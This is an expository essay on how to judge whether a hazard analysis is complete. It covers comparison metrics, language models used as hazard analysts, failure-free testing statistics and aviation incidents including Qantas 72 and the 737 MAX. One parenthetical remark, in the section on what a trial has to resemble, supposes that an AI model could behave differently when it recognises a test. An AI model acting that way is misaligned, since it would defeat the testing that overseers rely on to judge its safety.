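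Jouko Suokas, of the Technical Research Centre of Finland, proposed three measures in 1985 that keep these kinds of comparison apart. As Caseley and colleagues report them, they are:

- Reliability: the hazards one person or team found, divided by all the hazards anyone found in the experiment.
- Coverage: the hazards found with a method, divided by all those found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for.
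- Validity: the hazards in accident reports that analysts also found with the method, divided by all the hazards in those reports.

For HAZOP, reliability reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and it dropped as low as 50 per cent when Suokas included deviations and constant safety pitfalls. Coverage was 89 per cent and validity 71 per cent. Coverage is higher partly because its denominator leaves out anything the method isn't designed to find, which makes it related to relative completeness. Validity's denominator comes from outside the experiment, but Caseley and colleagues point out that a system may go out of service before its accidents have revealed all its hazards. Suokas's studies also found that experience didn't always help, and in one of them the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

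Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, describe a "significant gap" between the accident scenarios that companies running chemical plants foresee and those that occur in major accidents. Their evidence is a literature review and accident rates in the Netherlands and Belgium, which fell for years and then levelled off. They believe the gap explains much of this plateau. It might, but ageing equipment could also keep accident rates up, and we can't work out from a plateau what fraction of scenarios a company has missed.

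Lindhout and colleagues' more useful evidence is an inventory of 44 risks drawn from regulators' experience in the Dutch chemical industry, sorted by how much people know about each. They classed only one as completely unknown. Nine were familiar enough for a company to act on immediately, and for seven, people knew little more than that they existed. The reasons they give for incomplete assessments include companies analysing only the worst case in a group of scenarios, considering only single failures, or learning poorly from past accidents. The omitted antibiotic doses would fit the last of these. In an earlier paper, *Unknown Risk*, Lindhout (2019) concluded that "no risk assessment will ever be complete", but the argument was largely philosophical.

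### Students with three methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that analysts find more hazards with STPA than with older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested this claim with 21 students in Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and the TCAS collision warning system for aircraft. After each two-hour session, each group handed in a list of safety requirements for the software.

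| Method | Mean "recall" | Mean "coverage" | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements a group reported with one method, divided by the total reported with all three. The three values in the first column therefore add up to 1, and the 44 per cent for STPA is its share of that total, not the share students found of all the requirements there were to find. Three flawless analyses of equal length would have scored a third each. A group can also raise a method's score by splitting one requirement into two.

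Coverage in this experiment is the share of requirement types, such as those dealing with a missing input or a wrong output, that a group identified, which differs from Suokas's measure. On average, students using STPA missed 30 per cent of the types that the three methods found together, and students using fault trees missed 60 per cent. This supports Leveson and Thomas's ranking, at least for beginners analysing software, and suggests that a team using STPA still benefits from a second method. However, there were only nine group results, and experienced engineers might do better with any of the three methods.

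### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can produce a second list of hazards in minutes, sometimes including ones people have missed. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes work by Xu in which ChatGPT suggested failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had overlooked. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on STPA for an emergency braking system and for electricity demand management. They found it unreliable without human intervention, but thought that with careful design it might outperform experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, were less impressed with ChatGPT and Gemini working alone, partly because the models failed to follow up on their own earlier answers.

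A hazard list can also closely resemble an expert's when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four produced HAZOP worksheets that scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the validity figures probably understate what current models can do, but a high similarity score still doesn't show that the scenarios are valid.

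*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the car industry. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models received details such as the road, the weather and the speeds, and had to describe what could happen and to whom. Most scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events leading to harm was 0.2.

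In one example, the experts described the car running downhill into a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while a model described a straight road and left out the distance. Wu and colleagues count this as an omission of context. The scenario printed with the example includes the distance but not the slope, so the experts may have added the slope from their own knowledge.

The models also did poorly at rating the risk. The best scored 0.261 for the car industry's safety classes, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few simple rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the results often got worse. The models then put 41 per cent of the cases that needed a safety class into the category that needs none, up from 15 per cent. Because the test supplies the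 malfunction, it doesn't measure how many hazards a model would miss on a new system.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deals with omissions by building a tool around the model. For every command in the control structure, the tool creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system this way. The paper calls this approach "completeness by construction", and it stops a model from skipping a slot. But the model also writes the control structure, with no such check, and a command missing from that structure gets no slots.

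They also ran the tool on its own design to see whether it would recover the 29 safety principles they had written for it. A pair of stronger models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15, so better models should miss less. A strong model may well include the question of what the warehouse robots do when a fire alarm sounds, because it was trained on text about evacuations, even if nobody on the team has been through one.

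That advantage is hard to measure when researchers grade models against experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to decide which of 75 hazard-loss pairs from worked examples in the *STPA Handbook* belonged together. Some of its apparent false alarms were real links that the experts hadn't marked, so grading against the experts' list would count them as mistakes. Capture-recapture is also less reliable here, because models trained on much the same text probably find the same hazards easy to identify. Two of them could agree closely and make the estimate of the total far too low.

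### What a comparison can prove

A single real hazard that is within the scope of the analysis and missing from the list proves that the list is incomplete. No amount of agreement proves the opposite. Suppose two teams analyse the warehouse robot from the same floor plan, which doesn't show the alarms, and both list the same 40 hazards. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, and each team appears to have found everything, but the fire is on neither list. Caseley and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 20 of the same ones. The estimate is 30. The first team may have been perfect, or the second may have noticed only what was obvious. (Good-Turing estimation, which uses failures seen only once in testing, needs no second team but has its own assumptions.)

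Comparisons are still worth making because they reveal particular hazards that a team can then control. The Ministry of Defence's comparison cost little, and it allowed the ministry to tell the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try STPA and compare the results with the hazards they already know about. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down whatever they rule out of scope and return to it regularly. Their own FMEA group had discussed whether patients understood their treatment, a central safety issue in the clinic's earlier work, but left it off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis.

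## What testing before deployment can show about unknown failures

A trial can reveal hazards that nobody has written down, which comparing two lists of hazards cannot do. A robot that hits a mannequin has failed whether or not anyone predicted the cause. If a company's robots complete a trial without a collision, the company has evidence about every cause of collision that could have arisen during the trial, including causes missing from the hazard log. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how long the trial lasted.

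### The limit after a trial with no failures

Suppose the robot fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it gets through n hours with no failure is e^(−λn). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set the probability to 5 per cent:

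e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 hours without a collision, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 0.003 per hour, or one collision every 333 hours. Six weeks of continuous running without a collision therefore can't rule out an average of one collision a fortnight.

To show that a system's failure rate is below some target r per hour, a company needs 3/r hours of testing without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without failure, or about 340,000 years. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about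 a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to do this. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take about four million miles without one.

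All this assumes that no one dies in the trial. If the company allows for one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for researchers to estimate a death rate similar to the human one to within 20 per cent. That would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet, as the software engineering researcher Jones (2025) points out in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, where he questions the use of only 100 autonomous vehicles. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 275 million miles in under six months and the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is deployment. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 270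 million miles by mid-2026, in a service already open to customers.

### What the trial has to resemble

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of a safety system that responds correctly to 4,602 test demands in a row. An assessor can then claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The claim assumes that each test case is as likely to come up in the trial as in real use, and that the oracle (whoever or whatever decides whether the system passed) makes no mistakes.

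For the warehouse robots, the fire breaks both assumptions. If an alarm sounds once in five years on average, a 1,000-hour trial has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. And if one did sound, a tester working from the robots' requirements would record a pass. (An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would break the first assumption in another way.)

A trial also counts only the outcomes that somebody has decided to count. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the car industry's standard ISO 21448 deals with automatic emergency braking. In the standard's worked example, the system may not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. An annex converts that limit into a driving distance, using the same kind of formula as above. Driving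 that distance would reveal unwanted braking from any cause, such as a reflection nobody had thought of, but engineers calculate a distance only for dangerous behaviours they have already identified.

Under these conditions, testing works well for modest reliability targets. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that its software protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. The regulators accepted that figure on other evidence, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence, as Bishop and colleagues report.

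### Even odds of another clean run

A 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate means that a system with a worse rate would probably have failed during the trial. It doesn't give the probability that the system will survive next month. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability with Bayes' theorem, which combines what an observer believed before the trial with what the trial showed.

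They first took an observer who knows nothing about the system and treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's belief in each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become implausible. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all the values gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A robot that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without a failure. After 1,000 hours without failing, its chance of running without failure is one half for another 1,000 hours, about 1 in 11 for another 10,000, and about 1 in 1,000 for another million.

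Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how they built the system. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe before a test to give the system a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours after seeing it survive 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer already had to put the chance at 46 per cent, so the test added only four percentage points.

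Confidence in a new system could come from a good development method, but showing that the method is good also takes a long record. If a method has produced ten suitable systems in ten attempts, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. That leaves a one in 12 chance that the new system will fall short, even if it closely resembles the old ones.

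Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

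Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, removing the first six bugs cut the probability of failure on each input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. On that trend the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but the last would cause failures so rarely that testers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

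Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. They also corrected readers who had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini grants that the formulas require a car and the roads it uses to stay the same, and that they never do. He still thinks the calculation is useful, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

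### How often a system fails and how many ways it can fail

Suppose two robots each fail ten times in a 1,000-hour trial. One fails every time because of dust on its lens, while the other fails in ten different ways. Their failure rates are the same, but engineers can fix the first robot with one repair, and they should expect the second to keep failing in ways they haven't seen.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of such surprises during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate says that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose a longer trial of the warehouse robots produced these 50 failures:

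| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | 20 |
| Late braking with a heavy load | 15 |
| Person hidden by a pallet | 8 |
| Jacket mistaken for a person | 3 |
| Reflection from a wet floor | 1 |
| Loose strap hanging over the camera | 1 |
| Supervisor's tablet loses its connection | 1 |
| Two robots each waiting for the other to move | 1 |

Four kinds of failure appear only once in the record of 50, so the chance that failure number 51 will be of a new kind is about 4/50, or 8 per cent. Only the wet floor, the strap, the tablet and the waiting robots would each have been new to someone who had seen the other 49 failures. The next failure should be about as likely to be new as one picked at random from the 50 would have been to that person.

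Like capture-recapture, this estimate has limits. The unseen 8 per cent might be one kind of failure or hundreds of very rare ones, and some might be deadly. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the failures. If they group the reflection and the strap with the dust as "camera problems", only two kinds appear once and the estimate falls to 4 per cent. A trial with no failures gives no estimate. The unseen share can include blocking an exit during a fire only if alarms can sound during the trial and somebody would count the blocked exit as a failure.

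Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, similarly recommends in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) that companies track how often surprises occur during testing. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or something in the world that the designers didn't know about, not an ordinary programming mistake. Someone has to investigate each incident, including near misses and harmless odd behaviour, to tell whether it was a surprise or a programming mistake.

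Koopman reasons that if testing turns up a surprise every hour, surprises will be about that frequent after launch, and that hourly surprises are unlikely if hundreds of thousands of hours of testing turn up none. By the 3/n formula, the rate after 100,000 hours with no surprise could still be as high as one in about 33,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would drive that many hours in a day and a half.

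### Many rare failures or a few common ones

Koopman had earlier warned, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that if there are too many rare surprises, developers can't reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. Some invented figures show the difficulty. Imagine two cars that each fail once per million miles on average. One has ten failure modes, each arising once in 10 million miles. The other has 1,000 failure modes, each arising once in a billion miles. Developers drive each car 10 million miles, log the failures and then fix everything they have seen:

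| | Ten failure modes | 1,000 failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10 million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Different failure modes seen | about 6 | about 10 |
| Failure rate left after the repairs | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Good-Turing estimate before the repairs | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Miles needed to see 95 per cent of the modes | 30 million | 3 billion |

These figures are averages, and they assume that every repair works. Both companies see ten failures, but one has removed most of its risk and the other almost none. Each company could tell which situation it was in by checking whether any failures were repeats. The car with few failure modes has some of them at least twice, while the other car's ten failures are nearly always all different.

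Koopman suggests generalising from events on the road to whole classes of unusual situation, so that one repair could cover many entries in a hazard log. The car would also need to detect when it was facing something new, so that it could stay safe even if it didn't recognise the situation.

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the problem is hard because dangerous events are rare and a driving scene has a vast number of variables, such as the weather, the road layout and how each person nearby behaves. They don't consider it essential whether the distribution has a heavy tail. A learning system gets almost no information from most of its data under these conditions. Ordinary examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, they write, while existing techniques for uneven data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The imbalance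 grows as a car becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The two accounts differ on a car with only one failure mode left. In Koopman's account, developers are nearly finished, because the risk is gone once they find and repair that failure mode. Liu and Feng would still expect trouble, because a car may meet jaywalkers too rarely to learn to predict them, even though everyone knows jaywalkers exist. Their main remedy is to give the system more data on rare events. That helps with jaywalkers, but developers wouldn't know what data to collect for a hazard nobody has thought of.

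### Simulation and accelerated tests

In a simulator, developers don't have to wait for a rare event. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000. A developer can simulate the child on every second trip, which makes the event 5,000 times as common, and then divide the weight of each resulting crash by 5,000 to recover the true rate. For a simple, well-understood event, this method, called importance sampling, greatly reduces the amount of simulated driving needed. In a longer version of their article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that the uncertainty of the result can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most methods of this kind have handled only simple scenes. They have developed a way to train simulated traffic only on the dangerous moments, which greatly reduces one source of this uncertainty.

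Testers can save time by feeding a system inputs faster than they would arrive in use, if the system would otherwise sit idle between them. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure probability in 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

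Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, can be trusted. If a simulated warehouse leaves out fires and alarms, a million hours of testing won't show how the system responds to them. The 3/n formula, applied to those hours, would still give a very low failure rate, but that rate would apply only to a warehouse where fires and alarms never occur.

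Many car developers prefer to test a catalogue of difficult situations, such as a cyclist swerving at dusk, instead of accumulating test miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop. Even if the car passes every test, the chance of a crash on a random trip remains unknown, because covering the catalogue doesn't show how often each situation arises or what the catalogue omits. The tests may also find faults that would rarely occur on the road. Fixing many faults that would each appear once in 5,000 years can improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years, and ordinary driving tends to reveal the more frequent ones. In the paper's models, however, neither approach is better in every case.

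Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten road testing without losing confidence in the result. Every approach they reviewed had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and they found nothing that could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Counting what engineers already know

Most companies already have some evidence about a vehicle's safety when they start a road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take this evidence into account without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and people rarely have grounds for so much detail. With the conservative method, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and then calculates the least favourable full set of prior beliefs consistent with them.

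In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure before the road test that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and says nothing about the other 10 per cent. The least favourable case puts that 10 per cent on a car only just worse than a human driver, since a much worse one would soon reveal itself. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95 per cent confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Every mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because the bad car's death rate is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile higher than the good car's:

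9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 19

This gives n ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure at the start, the initial odds are 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, on checks of simple backup systems such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and on how similar systems have performed over long use. The record of similar systems is the most useful here because it includes failures that their designers hadn't foreseen. When a backup system is checked against its requirements, any gap in the hazard analysis carries over into the 90 per cent, so an assessor who uses that figure to show that no serious hazard is missing is partly assuming what they set out to show.

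Changing the car also requires more test miles. Suppose the company updates the software after the car has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than in the original test. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

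The quality of the failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by letting a car carry out a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively.

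### Using early service as the test

If a company can't finish the test before deployment, it can deploy a little at a time and treat the early service as more testing. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and other researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping" and argue that it is inevitable, because any claim of very high safety made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. They use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk. According to Salako and Muhammad, this approach puts a lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for the next stretch. The company exposes few people at first, and the bound rises as safe miles accumulate.

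Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the ignorant observer gives a fleet with a million clean miles an even chance of driving another million without a failure, and the same odds apply each time the fleet doubles its total. If it drives only a nineteenth as far again, about 53,000 miles, the chance of a clean stage is 95 per cent. But for the same observer, the chance of going from one million clean miles to 275 million without a failure is 1 in 275, however many stages the company uses. Evidence from the design and from earlier systems should improve those odds. Working in stages lets the company stop after the first failure, while the fleet is small.

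For that to work, the company has to be able to pause or repair the fleet, and the first failure has to be one that society can bear. Society can bear a robot bumping a worker's shin at low speed, but it may not be able to bear the first failure of a reactor's protection system. The early customers should also resemble the later ones, because a robot's makers learn little about old warehouses with narrow aisles from a year of use in new ones with wide aisles.

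Staged release does at least expose the robots to events that a trial would probably miss. If an alarm sounds once in five years in each building, ten warehouses can expect about two alarms in total in the first year, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. Even then, the robots' logs will show that they detected people and slowed down correctly. The makers will learn about the blocked exits only if someone who was trying to get out tells them.

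## Failure modes that first appeared in service

People who write about accidents often claim that new failure modes come to light only through incidents, years after the designers have finished. The accident record seems to support them, but hindsight tends to merge four different situations. For the warehouse robots that block the exits during a fire, they would be:

- Nobody foresaw the problem, so the hazard log has no entry for it.
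- Someone foresaw it, but the team judged a daytime fire too unlikely to need a control.
- The team foresaw it and connected the robots to the alarm so that they would clear the aisles, but the connection failed on the day.
- The first robots were narrow enough for people to squeeze past, and the company later fitted wider shelving without repeating the analysis.

In the second and third situations, the hazard was on the list, but the team rated or controlled it incorrectly. In the fourth, the list may have been adequate at deployment and gone out of date afterwards. One accident can involve several of these situations, because engineers can foresee a hazard and still miss one of the routes to it.

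### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose-down twice without a command from its pilots. The first movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to work out what had happened, and its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the design process in unusual detail.

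The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large the wing stalls, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a high value. Three separate units supply the angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three to catch a faulty one. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live readings. On flight 72, this happened:

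1. Unit 1 sent a false reading, a spike lasting less than a second. The computers rejected it and held the previous value.
2. Unit 1 sent another spike, which was present at the moment the 1.2 seconds ran out.
3. The computers treated this reading as valid. It was 50.6 degrees, and averaging it with the normal reading from unit 2 gave 26 degrees.
4. The computers commanded the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, to move 10 degrees nose-down.

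The command lasted less than two seconds. Unit 1 sent a large number of spikes during the flight, and the computers filtered out almost all of them.

Airbus's safety assessment for the flight controls, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, had listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated it "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. But the analysts found only one way a false angle could cause this, with two units sending wrong data at the same time. They calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They had also considered a single faulty unit, including one that sent spikes, and concluded that the computers could handle it.

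Part of the reason was that the FMEA by the units' manufacturer didn't include the case of a unit repeatedly sending spikes marked as good data. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight.

The flaw came from a fix for an earlier problem. The A330 and A340 originally processed the angle in the same way as the older A320, without the 1.2-second hold. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an A340 were temporarily wrong and outvoted the correct one on the other side. Airbus redesigned the method late in development to deal with this, and the redesign introduced the hold. The European regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority wouldn't generally look closely at a change of this kind. Engineers had foreseen the hazard that occurred on flight 72, but they missed the failure mode that caused it.

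The aircraft types entered service in 1992, and by the end of 2009 they had flown more than 28 million hours. Flight 72 was the only known case of this failure. To see it once on average before launch, Airbus would have had to fly 100 aircraft around the clock for 32 years.

The ATSB divided one event by 28 million hours to get a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and found it acceptable because it was below the certification guidance's limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous event. That reading is generous, since the observed rate is about 36 times Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single event. Its 95 per cent upper limit is about 4.7 divided by 28 million, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is slightly above the limit in the guidance.

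The same unit, on the same aircraft, had already behaved in the same way for half an hour on a flight from Hong Kong in September 2006. The crew saw a stream of false alerts and eventually switched off the unit's air data, and the aircraft's flight path was not affected. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. The ATSB thinks they had good reasons not to investigate further, since equipment faults are common on modern aircraft and a backup had worked.

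Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. When the same fault struck another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data in 28 seconds. New software removed the 1.2-second hold and makes the computers reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle readings keep oscillating. Nobody has established why the units sent the spikes. The processor was probably attaching one measurement's label to another's value, so that an altitude might be sent labelled as an angle. The investigators judged most triggers unlikely, but they couldn't determine whether a high-energy particle from space had struck a chip.

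The ATSB believed Airbus could probably have found the flaw without an accident if its engineers had systematically examined what every type of input would do in each mode of the calculation, and particularly in the change from one mode to another. This check of relative completeness would have been feasible for such a small piece of software, though not for the whole flight control system. Someone would still have had to think of describing input spikes by their timing as well as their size. The investigators doubted that the automated safety analysis tools available in 2011 would have caught the flaw, because they worked from already known failure modes.

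### The A320 event of October 2025

The particle question came up again seventeen years later. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds and that the aircraft was probably switching at the time between two elevator aileron computers, which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident records, lists a height loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

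On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) that it had found "a vulnerability" in one type of this computer when it ran software version L104 and was exposed to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. In a broader public statement that day, Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt flight control data. European and American regulators issued emergency directives within hours. Airlines had to replace L104 before an aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

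FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* said the result was a temporary grounding of half the world's A320-family fleet. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the directive covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change. The agency estimated that the change would take three hours of labour and cost $255 per aircraft. For most aircraft, the remedy was to return to the previous software version, L103+.

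That doesn't establish what happened on the JetBlue flight. Airbus put its finding under a heading that included the words "root cause", but it reported a weakness in the software, and a computer can have a weakness that plays no part in a particular event. American investigators sent the aircraft's computers to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination. The investigators' preliminary account mentions the software's design only as a possible contributing factor. On 8 July 2026, the European regulator, EASA, replaced its emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which still bars L104 and still describes the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor".

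*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software could make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation. A particle can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1, and airliners don't use radiation-hardened chips because they are bigger, heavier and slower. Designers mostly rely on several channels doing the same calculation, so that the others outvote a corrupted one. Software adds a second layer of protection. The landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, and restored any copy that no longer matched. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't check and that had too little of this software protection, but says this is a guess.

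Particle strikes were a known hazard. The ATSB had advised designers in 2011 to build in specific protection against them, and regulators have since published guidance. The earlier software apparently had enough protection, so this case best fits the fourth situation, a failure mode created by a later change. Nothing public shows whether the programmers overlooked particle strikes or relied on a safeguard that didn't work. According to FlightGlobal, the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, so here, as with the A330, an attempt to make the aircraft safer seems to have introduced the danger.

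A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* found it astonishing that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The same message cites a Reuters report in which Thales said it wasn't responsible for the software behind the function in question. If so, the knowledge needed to spot the problem was split between companies, as it had been for the A330.

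### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's hazard analysis for the 737 MAX included the failure that later occurred in service. The aircraft entered service in May 2017 with a new function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS took the angle from one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

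Boeing's hazard assessment had considered MCAS operating when it shouldn't, and rated this "major" in normal flight, two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the airline crews did. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

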